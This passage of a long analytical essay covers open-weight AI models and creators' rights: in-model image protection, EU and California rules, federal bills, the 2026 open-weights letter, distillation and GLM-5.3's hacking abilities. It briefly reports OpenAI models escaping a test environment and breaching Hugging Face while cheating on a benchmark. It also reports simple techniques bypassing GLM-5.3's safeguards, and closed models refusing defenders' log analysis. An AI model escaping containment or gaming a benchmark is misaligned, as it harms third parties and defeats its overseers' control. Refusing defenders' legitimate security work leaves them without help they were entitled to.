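
The test probably understates how much open and closed models differ in reproducing real people. Celebrities were the hardest subjects to reproduce, but the researchers used each model as its developer supplied it, without adapters. Users of open models can download an adapter made for a specific person to get a convincing likeness. The researchers also left out artistic style, the subject of most illustrators' complaints. The photograph-trained model that Ren and colleagues taught to imitate artists is better evidence on style.

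### Glaze and protection inside the model

Artists can try to make their pictures harder for AI models to learn from. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. People hardly notice the changes, but a model trained on the picture learns a distorted version of the style. Other tools make similar changes to photographs to disrupt attempts to edit them with AI.

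The artist has to do all the work, and pictures already in circulation stay unprotected. People can also undo the protective changes by cleaning the picture. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) points out that people who have the model's weights can instead train an adapter that ignores the protection. A survey of the field, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), notes a shortage of protections that developers build into models in advance.

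In October 2026 Kang, Park and Ahn described an attempt to build one that would survive open release. They worked with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Mist, a protective tool similar to Glaze. The method has three steps:

1. The developer trains the part of the model that reads and reconstructs pictures to respond to Mist's hidden changes. An ordinary picture comes out normally, and a protected one turns into a high-contrast pattern.
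2. The developer imitates an attacker who retrains the model to treat protected pictures as ordinary ones.
3. The developer adjusts the weights so that the protection still works after this simulated attack, and repeats the process.

To test the protection, the researchers edited protected and unprotected copies of the same pictures and scored how different the results looked. A higher score means the protection disrupted the edit more. The original model scored 0.225. Training it to recognise protected pictures raised the score to 0.751, but an attacker could remove that benefit by training the model for a single pass on 73 Monet paintings. With the added training against long simulated attacks, the model still scored 0.622 after 20 passes.

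The improvement also made the model less accurate for everyone who uses it. Its accuracy in reconstructing ordinary pictures fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, or roughly 3.3 times as much squared error. A second run kept a score of only 0.495, and the researchers did not try an attack designed to beat their method. They describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

The experiment tested edits to individual pictures, so it doesn't show that the method would stop someone from training an adapter on an artist's style. It also assumes that attackers can't get an unprotected copy of the parts that the developer changed. They can already get one for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the assumption could hold only for a new model that its developer had never released without the protection.

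## 2023 to 2026: Whether open developers are exempt from duties to creators

Copyright lawsuits are slow and expensive, so creators have also asked legislators for rules that apply before anyone has proved infringement. They want developers to disclose what their models were trained on, and they want the right to sue suppliers of tools that clone voices or faces. Developers of open models have usually replied that such rules should be lighter for them, or should at least fit the way they release their work. European negotiators were the first to face this question, when they wrote the AI Act.

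### What the EU excuses

Article 53 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets four duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It exempts open-source developers from two of them, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Excused | Required |
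| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |

A company that can download a model and read about its design needs less paperwork from the developer, but it still can't tell whose paintings the model was trained on. The Act keeps the two copyright duties because, according to its preamble, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

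The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the limit in California's SB 1047. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. This limit makes almost no difference to illustrators, because the copyright duties apply to smaller models too.

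The exemption doesn't cover every open-weight model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it forbids commercial use or limits the number of users, so neither Llama 4 nor Bria's FIBO would qualify. However, the Act doesn't require open-source developers to publish their training data, whereas the Open Source Initiative's definition comes close to requiring this.

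The same guidelines leave a gap that matters to artists. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter uses a tiny fraction of that, so a person who trains one on a few dozen of an illustrator's paintings doesn't have to publish a summary of them, although copyright law still applies.

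### Who asked for which limit

GitHub, which hosts software code, had represented open-source developers in the negotiations since 2021, according to its *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023). The company asked the European Parliament for a "tailored exemption" and worked on a joint letter with open-culture groups and AI developers. Its partners on a 2023 policy paper included Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and LAION.

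Creative Commons thought open developers should still have some duties. The day before a negotiating session on 24 October 2023, it published the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) with Communia, a European association that defends the public domain. The statement supports disclosure of training data in general, not only copyrighted works. It asks for lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial projects and models developed with open-source software, because heavy duties might leave AI to a few rich firms. It also says that developers should not have to "literally list out every item in the training content".

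Parliament's draft of June 2023 required a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, and rightsholders' trade bodies campaigned to keep this duty in the final law and make it specific enough to use. Under the resulting compromise, the summary must cover all training content, as Creative Commons and Communia wished, and be "sufficiently detailed", but the preamble says that officials will not check it work by work.

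Safety advocates focused on a different part of the law. The Future of Life Institute and others wanted binding duties for the most capable models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred to let developers regulate themselves. The clause denying the exemption to models with systemic risk fits the advocates' aims, since publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it less dangerous. Creators and safety advocates each benefit from a limit on the same exemption, but the two limits are independent.

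### The code that rightsholders rejected

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers may sign to show how they comply. In March 2025 a broad coalition of European authors', performers' and publishers' groups rejected the third draft and said having no code would be better. They argued that the draft set the standard too low to help anyone whose work a developer had used.

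The Commission published the final code in July. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect data, to avoid known piracy sites, to follow websites' instructions to automated crawlers, and to take complaints from rightsholders. They must also use technical safeguards against infringing output. Closed developers have to ban infringing uses in their terms of service, while developers of open-source models only have to warn users in the documentation. This difference is hard to avoid because an open-source licence can't restrict what people use a model for, but a warning gives songwriters little protection.

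The official template for training summaries also disappointed rightsholders. A developer must name the large datasets it used and list the top 10% of the websites it scraped, by amount of material taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. The list might well include a stock-photo library, but almost certainly not an illustrator's portfolio site with perhaps 200 pictures. At the end of July the coalition said the Commission had largely ignored the people these rules were meant to protect.

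The duties took effect in August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, so the 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab found no summary may not all be in breach. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For an open-weight model, such an order would stop only the official downloads, so a regulator can achieve much more by checking the data summary before or soon after release than by objecting a year later.

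### AB 412: the right to ask

The EU's summary lists the websites a developer scraped most heavily, while California's AB 412 would have let artists ask about particular works. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan presented the bill in Sacramento on 18 March 2025, with three sponsors that represent creators: SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA). Joely Fisher, SAG-AFTRA's secretary-treasurer, said that AI companies should not "harvest others' intellectual property in the dark" (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

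The bill changed a good deal over the next 15 months. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) sets out how the version of June 2026 would have worked:

1. A developer puts a request form on its website.
2. The owner of a work registered with the U.S. Copyright Office proves their identity and gives the registration number. One request can cover many works, but an owner can normally make only one request per model every three months.
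3. The developer searches its training data and other records for the work, including cropped, resized or otherwise altered copies.
4. Within 30 days, the developer sends the owner a list of the works it found.
5. If it doesn't, the owner can sue for $1,000 for each day of delay, or for actual damages if those are higher.

A developer that answered 1,000 illustrators ten days late might owe $10 million in penalties, at $1,000 per illustrator per day. Bauer-Kahan agreed to an amendment that gave developers 30 days' notice before a lawsuit. They could send the missing answers during that time, so only a company that kept ignoring requests would have faced penalties that large.

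AB 412 did not address whether developers could train on a work. According to *Standing strong* (2026), a supporter's account of the hearing on 23 June, NAVA president Tim Friedlander told senators that the bill "simply offers rights holders the ability to inquire". Illustrators, musicians, voice actors and two high-school students filled the room and the corridor outside to speak for the bill, many at their own expense.

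The committee's staff explained that the answer would help artists, because proving infringement requires showing that the other side had access to the work. An artist whose pictures are not widely known may see an AI image that closely resembles one of them and be unable to tell copying from coincidence without filing a lawsuit, which few illustrators can afford.

### Which open models AB 412 would have spared

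AB 412 contained no exemption for open weights. It exempted models trained only on datasets that the developer or someone else had released to the public free of charge. It also exempted models whose training data was fully licensed, owned by the developer or free of registered works, and models that universities or governments used only for non-commercial research.

A model trained on the Common Pile would have qualified for the exemption, since anyone can download that collection. Llama would not have, because Meta publishes the weights but not the training data. Stable Diffusion is harder to classify, because LAION published links to the pictures rather than the pictures themselves. On the whole, it was sensible to exempt developers who publish their training data, because artists who can search the data themselves have less need to send the developer a request.

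The bill applied to a developer that used a model commercially in California or made it available for "reasonably foreseeable commercial use". A genuine open-source licence has to permit commercial use, so releasing a model under one could meet the second condition. Oddly, a hobbyist who published a substantially modified model under such a licence might have had to answer requests, but might have avoided that duty by banning commercial use.

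EFF's *A.B. 412* (2026), a letter opposing the bill as it stood on 28 May, makes a similar complaint. EFF welcomed the exemption for universities and governments but noted that it did not cover "other non-commercial development or open-source experimentation". It thought the burden would fall on independent developers who adjust existing models, and would strengthen the large companies that could afford to comply. Later amendments limited the bill to commercial uses, and a developer had to search only the records it kept. Someone who had fine-tuned Llama could have searched the fine-tuning set but not Meta's data, so the search, though inexpensive, would have been of limited use to the artist.

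### Could developers have complied?

EFF mainly objected that the task was impossible. The Copyright Office has no system for automated, large-scale searches of its records, and photographers can register pictures in groups with little information about each one. Flickr may host both registered and unregistered photographs, and a developer can't go through billions of pictures to work out which have owners on file. Mullin (2026) made the same case to EFF's supporters in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*.

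The amendments of 11 June addressed much of this by requiring the owner to come forward with a registration number. The developer would then be looking for one known work, which is a far easier search. Developers could use content fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a picture or recording that stay similar after someone crops or compresses it. The search could still be difficult, because a registration number does not contain the work itself and the bill exempted owners from sending a copy good enough to train on. A small thumbnail might be enough to find a painting, but it's less obvious what a novelist or a singer would send.

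Opponents also objected to the bill on legal grounds. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the June hearing that federal courts had not yet settled whether training infringes copyright, and that California should not presume the answer. EFF added that many copyright owners were already suing despite uncertainty about the training data. That is true of publishers and record companies, but it doesn't help a concept artist who can't pay a lawyer to find out whether there is a case.

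Federal law also bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. The committee's staff thought AB 412 would probably survive that rule, because it did not forbid training or require payment. They were less sure about a second rule, which bars state laws that obstruct the purposes of a federal law, because the courts have not said clearly how it applies to copyright.

Eisgrau also argued that artists now have their own tools, such as Glaze. But no one can use Glaze to find out what a model has already learned.

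Creative Commons, Public Knowledge, the R Street Institute and many business groups also opposed the bill. Creative Commons had supported disclosure in Brussels but objected there to reporting on individual works, so its position was fairly consistent. Mozilla, Hugging Face and GitHub were not on the committee's list of opponents.

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. Two months later it stalled in the Senate and became a two-year bill. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) described the delay as a victory for innovation and fair use. In June 2026 two Senate committees approved the bill, the second by 12 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It then went to the appropriations committee's suspense file, where bills wait for a decision on their cost. The committee held it there on 13 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 412*. The two-year session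 ended that month, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

### SB 1000 and the irrevocable licence

While AB 412 was failing, a bill about labels divided the open-source movement. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, with the developer's name, the system's version, the time and an identifying code. The mark could help an illustrator show that a picture sold under the illustrator's name was generated by AI, though it doesn't identify whose work the model learned from.

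The Act at first covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. State senator Josh Becker's SB 1000 proposed to remove that threshold. According to a Senate committee analysis reproduced by CalMatters, the change was meant to extend the duty to people "who download and modify open-source systems".

The argument was over what a developer must do when someone removes the marking feature from a downloaded copy. Existing law required developers to revoke that person's licence. The June draft of SB 1000 kept a softer version of this requirement. A developer had to require compliance in its licence and terminate an identifiable user's rights within 72 hours of learning that the user had broken the rule. The user then had to stop using or sharing the system. The draft did not require developers to look for offenders.

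GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes the image generator Flux, jointly asked for changes. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that a programmer who builds a product on someone else's code knows the owner can't withdraw permission later. Nobody could offer that assurance if California required revocation. The coalition also considered the clause unnecessary, because anyone who modifies a system and offers it to the public has duties of their own under the Act. It wanted California to follow the EU's code on marking AI content, which lets open developers simply tell users about good practice in their documentation.

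### The Conservancy's reply

Some of the sharpest criticism of this letter came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) called the coalition's claims disinformation and made three arguments.

The first was that the dispute was moot, because none of the widely used AI systems is free software. Kühn described them as thin programs on the user's computer that connect to secret software on a company's server. That is accurate for ChatGPT but not for Flux. Black Forest Labs has released one version of Flux under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence, and people run it at home. The Conservancy's template letter for supporters, Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), makes the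 narrower, more defensible claim that these companies release no "end-to-end" system under an open-source licence. Apache-licensed weights without the training data would not count as one.

Kühn's second argument was about permissive licences such as MIT, which let people do nearly anything with the code. He agreed that these licences are irrevocable, but said they also let a distributor add terms, so a company could release a model under MIT with an extra clause that satisfied California's law. Someone replying to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) pointed out that a clause restricting how people may modify the model would stop the licence from being open source, since the definition of open source includes freedom to modify. The company could therefore comply only by giving up the open-source status that the coalition wanted to protect.

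Kühn's third argument was about copyleft licences, chiefly the GPL, which require anyone who passes on a modified program to do so on the same terms. The GPL ends for people who break its conditions, and it requires distributors to stop distributing if an outside obligation makes it impossible to follow the licence. Kühn concluded, correctly, that the GPL already provided for a law like California's. But the termination clause would not apply to a user who strips out a watermark, because the GPL permits that change. Under the other clause, a model developer who could not meet both sets of obligations would have to stop distributing the model, which is the outcome the coalition was warning about.

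The coalition therefore had the stronger argument about licences. Kühn's suspicion of its motives may still have been fair, since Microsoft owns GitHub and sells AI products that the Act covers. He also thought the law's aims were good, and noted that the coalition had not named any system whose distribution the clause would prevent.

WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record human rights abuses and prove that their footage is real, found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive. In August it asked Becker to keep the termination clause as drafted because it regarded termination as the only way to stop a user who had removed the marks, a reason that had little to do with the GPL. It added that if only some AI content carries marks, viewers learn that the marks mean nothing.

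### What became law

SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, gave the coalition most of what it had asked for on licences. Developers no longer have to put the rule into the licence and need only tell users about their duties. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure. When a developer learns that an identifiable user has removed the marks, it has 72 hours to terminate the licence or send a notice. A user who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and must report which it has done. If the user does neither, the developer tells the state's attorney general.

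Black Forest Labs can therefore leave the Apache licence as it is, because the order to stop comes from the state, which can forbid a use that the copyright owner allows. WITNESS lost mandatory licence termination, but people who strip out the marks still face a consequence if the developer knows who they are. The developer usually won't know this when anyone can download the model anonymously.

Losing the user threshold may matter more to open developers than the licence clause did. The August commentary *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* argues that a large company's duties now apply to anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion that Californians can download, although the bill lets small developers point users to someone else's checking tool. It also points to a 2025 rule that, from 1 January 2027, bars sites offering model weights from knowingly hosting a system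 that leaves out the marks. With the threshold gone, that rule could extend to nearly every image, video and audio generator on Hugging Face.

The law also requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. According to the commentary, people with the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon. The text doesn't make clear whether the feasibility wording exempts open models from this standard or whether no open model can meet it. An exemption is more likely, since the legislature had just rewritten the licence clause to accommodate open developers. Until a court or the attorney general confirms that reading, a cautious hosting site might refuse uploads from people who can't prove that their models comply.

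### Federal bills on replicas and training data

The federal NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness and let them sue people who publish replicas without permission. SAG-AFTRA and the major record companies back it, and so do YouTube and OpenAI.

Under the bill, a person could also be liable for offering a product or service that is designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Stable Diffusion is probably safe under this test because it has many other uses, but an adapter that only reproduces one actor's face is not. Most of the celebrity models that Civitai once hosted were of this kind.

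This is much narrower than the liability proposed in the deepfake letter of February 2024, because NO FAKES largely spares the developer of the base model and places liability on whoever adds the face. That helps explain why OpenAI could support it. The bill is also relatively favourable to open developers, who would not have to guarantee how strangers use their weights. EFF still opposes it, partly because it thinks the clause on tools would expose toolmakers to costly lawsuits even when they ought to win.

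On 10 February 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act, which concerns training data. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, welcomed it the same day as an answer to the "urgent need" for transparency about copyrighted works in models released to the public. A similar bill that Schiff proposed in the House in 2024 would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a model.

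The timing of disclosure would matter most for open-weight models. If an illustrator learns a month before release that a model was trained on her paintings, she can object, negotiate or go to court while one company still holds the only copies. A disclosure after release, like the answers AB 412 would have required, may help her win damages, but the model stays in circulation.

### Whether safety groups returned the favour

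SAG-AFTRA and many actors supported SB 1047 in 2024, although it did nothing for them as performers. Over the next two years, safety groups had several chances to support creators in the same way.

| Measure | Recorded position of AI safety groups |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supported duties for the most capable models; the copyright duties were mainly the rightsholders' cause |
| AB 412 | None registered in support or opposition |
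| SB 1000 | None registered by 16 June 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Had campaigned for liability for deepfake tools in 2024, which is not the same as endorsing this bill |
| CLEAR Act | None named in the Copyright Alliance's statement |

AB 412 is the clearest test because the committee published full lists. It was supported by over 23,000 individuals and more than 30 organisations, from the Writers Guild of America West to the California Democratic Party. The supporters did not include the Center for AI Safety or Encode Justice, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. They also did not include the Future of Life Institute or ControlAI, which had campaigned alongside SAG-AFTRA against deepfakes. The closest to an AI policy group among the supporters was Transparency Coalition.ai, which works on disclosure rather than catastrophic risk.

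California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) lists three supporters of SB 1000. A fellow at one of them, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined NAVA in asking Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. But the list is weaker evidence about the alliance because it predates the fight over licences and also includes no creators' group.

Safety groups' silence on AB 412 doesn't show that they were hostile to it. None of them joined EFF and the business lobby in opposing the bill, and small organisations can't write to the legislature about every AI bill. The performers wrote to Newsom after SB 1047 had passed, when he was deciding whether to sign it. AB 412 died in committee, where a letter from a safety group would have drawn far less attention.

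The performers' letters can also be seen as returning a favour, because safety groups had been campaigning against deepfakes since February 2024, seven months before SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047. On that view, neither side owed the other anything by 2025. But the safety groups had helped with imitation, where creators' complaints overlap with the groups' own worries about misuse. AB 412's requirements would not have made any model safer, and the performers' former allies did not join them in supporting it.

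## 2026: The dispute over powerful open-weight models

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) that the release rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the reported idea as a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

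SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers before they released a model. A ban on use would apply to people who download a model that a foreign company has already published. The government could enforce such a ban most easily against businesses that obey the law anyway.

The supply of open models had moved to China since the protest outside Meta's office. Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about open models, gives a timeline of the main releases in *Open Language Models* (2026). Every entry for 2023 comes from Meta or the French company Mistral. All four entries for 2026, which run to August, come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI. A rule that applied only to American developers would therefore have missed the leading suppliers.

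### How far open models trail closed ones

Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They test a new open-weight model, find a closed model that performed about as well, and compare the release dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, and found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months.

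A model's measured hacking ability depends on the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses short tasks that each require a particular hacking skill, and simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. A model might have most of the separate skills and still fail at a long attack.

Later estimates vary more. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

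In 2024, NTIA suggested watching closed models for early signs of what open models would soon do. A lead of three to seven months leaves little time to test the closed model, agree on the danger and prepare for it.

### The letter of 24 July

A coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded to talk of restrictions with an open letter. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives the total as more than 270 on 3 August.

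The signatories began by comparing open-weight models to open-source software. In the 1980s, they wrote, most people believed that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code, yet open-source programs now run most of the internet and many military systems. The comparison works well for the economic benefits of sharing but less well for safety, as Seger and colleagues had argued in 2023.

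They also argued that open models cut costs, because startups, universities and public bodies can build on them without training their own and reserve expensive frontier models for problems that need them. A hospital might use a small, cheap model to draft appointment letters and pay for a better one to help with difficult diagnoses. But this is mainly a reason to release modest models, and the dispute in Washington was about the most powerful ones.

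They also expected open weights to increase competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Kapoor and colleagues had doubted in 2024 that open weights would do much to reduce the concentration of chip and computing supply in a few companies. Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, was one of the letter's leaders.

The argument that open weights give customers more control is harder to dispute. A business that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data private and adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the product.

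The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that prohibition was still the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that outsiders may be unable to detect it.

An incident that month supported both points. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so the company used open models it could run itself. Developers of closed models could avoid such refusals by approving trusted defenders in advance, but a company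 under attack may not have time to apply and may not want to send its logs to a supplier.

The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, as Mozilla's 2023 statement did.

### Who signed

Many signatories had defended open models before, including Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and WOMBO, whose chief of staff had defended Stable Diffusion against Anna Eshoo's letter in 2022. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, also signed. That research needs access to weights, so Goodfire's reasons may resemble those EleutherAI gave NTIA.

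Several companies on the list make the tools that creators complain about. Black Forest Labs makes the image generator Flux, Runway sells video tools, and Resemble AI clones voices. Bria, which trains its image models on licensed pictures, also signed, so supporting open weights doesn't commit a company to training without permission.

Comcast's signature is more surprising because it owns Universal, one of the film studios that sued Midjourney in 2025. But a company can object to unlicensed training and still want to download models for its own use, and Comcast's large broadband business might use them. Spotify, another signatory, pays record companies and publishers for the music it streams but is not an association of rightsholders.

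No creators' union or rightsholders' trade association is on the 3 August list of signatories. SAG-AFTRA, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Copyright Alliance are absent, as are safety groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Their absence doesn't show that they opposed the letter, since most signatories are technology companies and the letter was about American competitiveness. The letter also offered creators very little, since the signatories wanted shared training datasets but did not mention copyright or say how anyone would get permission to use their contents.

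### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition.

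Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the model has open weights. He thinks the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services, in which case a ban on downloads would not affect it.

He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that act against their users' wishes. He thinks open weights can increase these risks because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the model. But he sees no use in forbidding American businesses to run these models, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a strong objection to the ban that officials were reportedly considering.

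Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work. That would be difficult because Chinese companies now release the leading open models, but he thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

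A test that applies equally to all models could still be harder for open ones to pass, because their developers can't count on safeguards that users can remove. SB 1047's rule on unreasonable risk would have been harder for open models to meet for this reason. Amodei wanted testing to settle whether open models are riskier, and pointed to work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on new training methods that might make open models safer.

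*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a less generous reading of the statement. Anthropic had endorsed only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. On that reading, Anthropic left readers to conclude that such models should not be released.

Amodei disagreed most clearly with the signatories about defence. They assumed that wide access would help defenders keep up. He replied that this may fail in biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. A hospital can patch a software flaw much faster, so the argument for giving defenders open models is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

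### Training one model on another's output

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Teaching the student to solve a problem this way can take far less computing power than the teacher's developer used.

The student learns most if its developer can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "patch" a probability of 0.7, "update" 0.2 and "restart" 0.1. If the student gives the same words probabilities of *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the training program adjusts its weights to reduce

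−(0.7 log *q*₁ + 0.2 log *q*₂ + 0.1 log *q*₃)

This is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Anyone with an open-weight model can read all of its probabilities. Customers of a closed model usually see little more than the text, so they need many more answers to learn the same thing.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology" by distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that an under secretary of state then called the alleged distillation a heist. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 went on sale on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

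The joke refutes the idea that Moonshot built all of Kimi K3 from Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in a short final round of training, or used older American models earlier. The officials' case was weak for a different reason. Researchers complained that the officials had offered no evidence. Some of the same researchers pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, so even proven distillation might not be theft of intellectual property. It could still break a company's terms of service.

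Amodei and the letter's signatories disagreed less about distillation than their public quarrel suggested. The signatories described it as an ordinary technique and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful cases, which Amodei said he also supported. He was more worried about the scale, because distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, which lets Chinese companies partly escape the limits on chip sales. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but couldn't put them ahead.

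Distilling a rival's model doesn't depend much on open weights, since a company can keep the resulting model closed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless linked the two when he warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

The signatories placed distillation in a long tradition of learning from existing technologies and improving them. Ben Brooks of Stability AI had made a similar defense of training on artists' pictures in 2023, telling senators that a model learns ideas and visual structures that nobody owns. American officials treated the two kinds of training differently. In July they described training on AI companies' output as theft, but in September the Justice Department supported OpenAI against publishers who want payment for training on their articles. The officials might answer that they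 objected to covert access on an industrial scale, not to learning itself.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn attacks

In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which gave the argument about dangerous open models a more concrete example. The company had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

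Z.AI held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security checks and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected partners access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developor had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Wagner saw the delay as a sign that risk management in China was improving. Concordia AI had some stake in that conclusion because it had written a risk framework with Z.AI.

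*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the precaution was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.AI planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it can check identities only on its own service.

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

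The finding about GLM-5.3's ability matters more than the comparison with Claude, because users could eventually have trained away stronger refusals. The finding comes from a competitor, but Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. They acknowledge that the model could help defenders too.

Lambert had taken the opposite view a few weeks before the end of October. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. He was answering people such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

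A rush of serious security flaws followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely kept to his position but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, difficult period of repairs. He also gave some safety advocates more credit for predicting instability rather than collapse. His newsletter, Interconnects AI, had signed the July letter.

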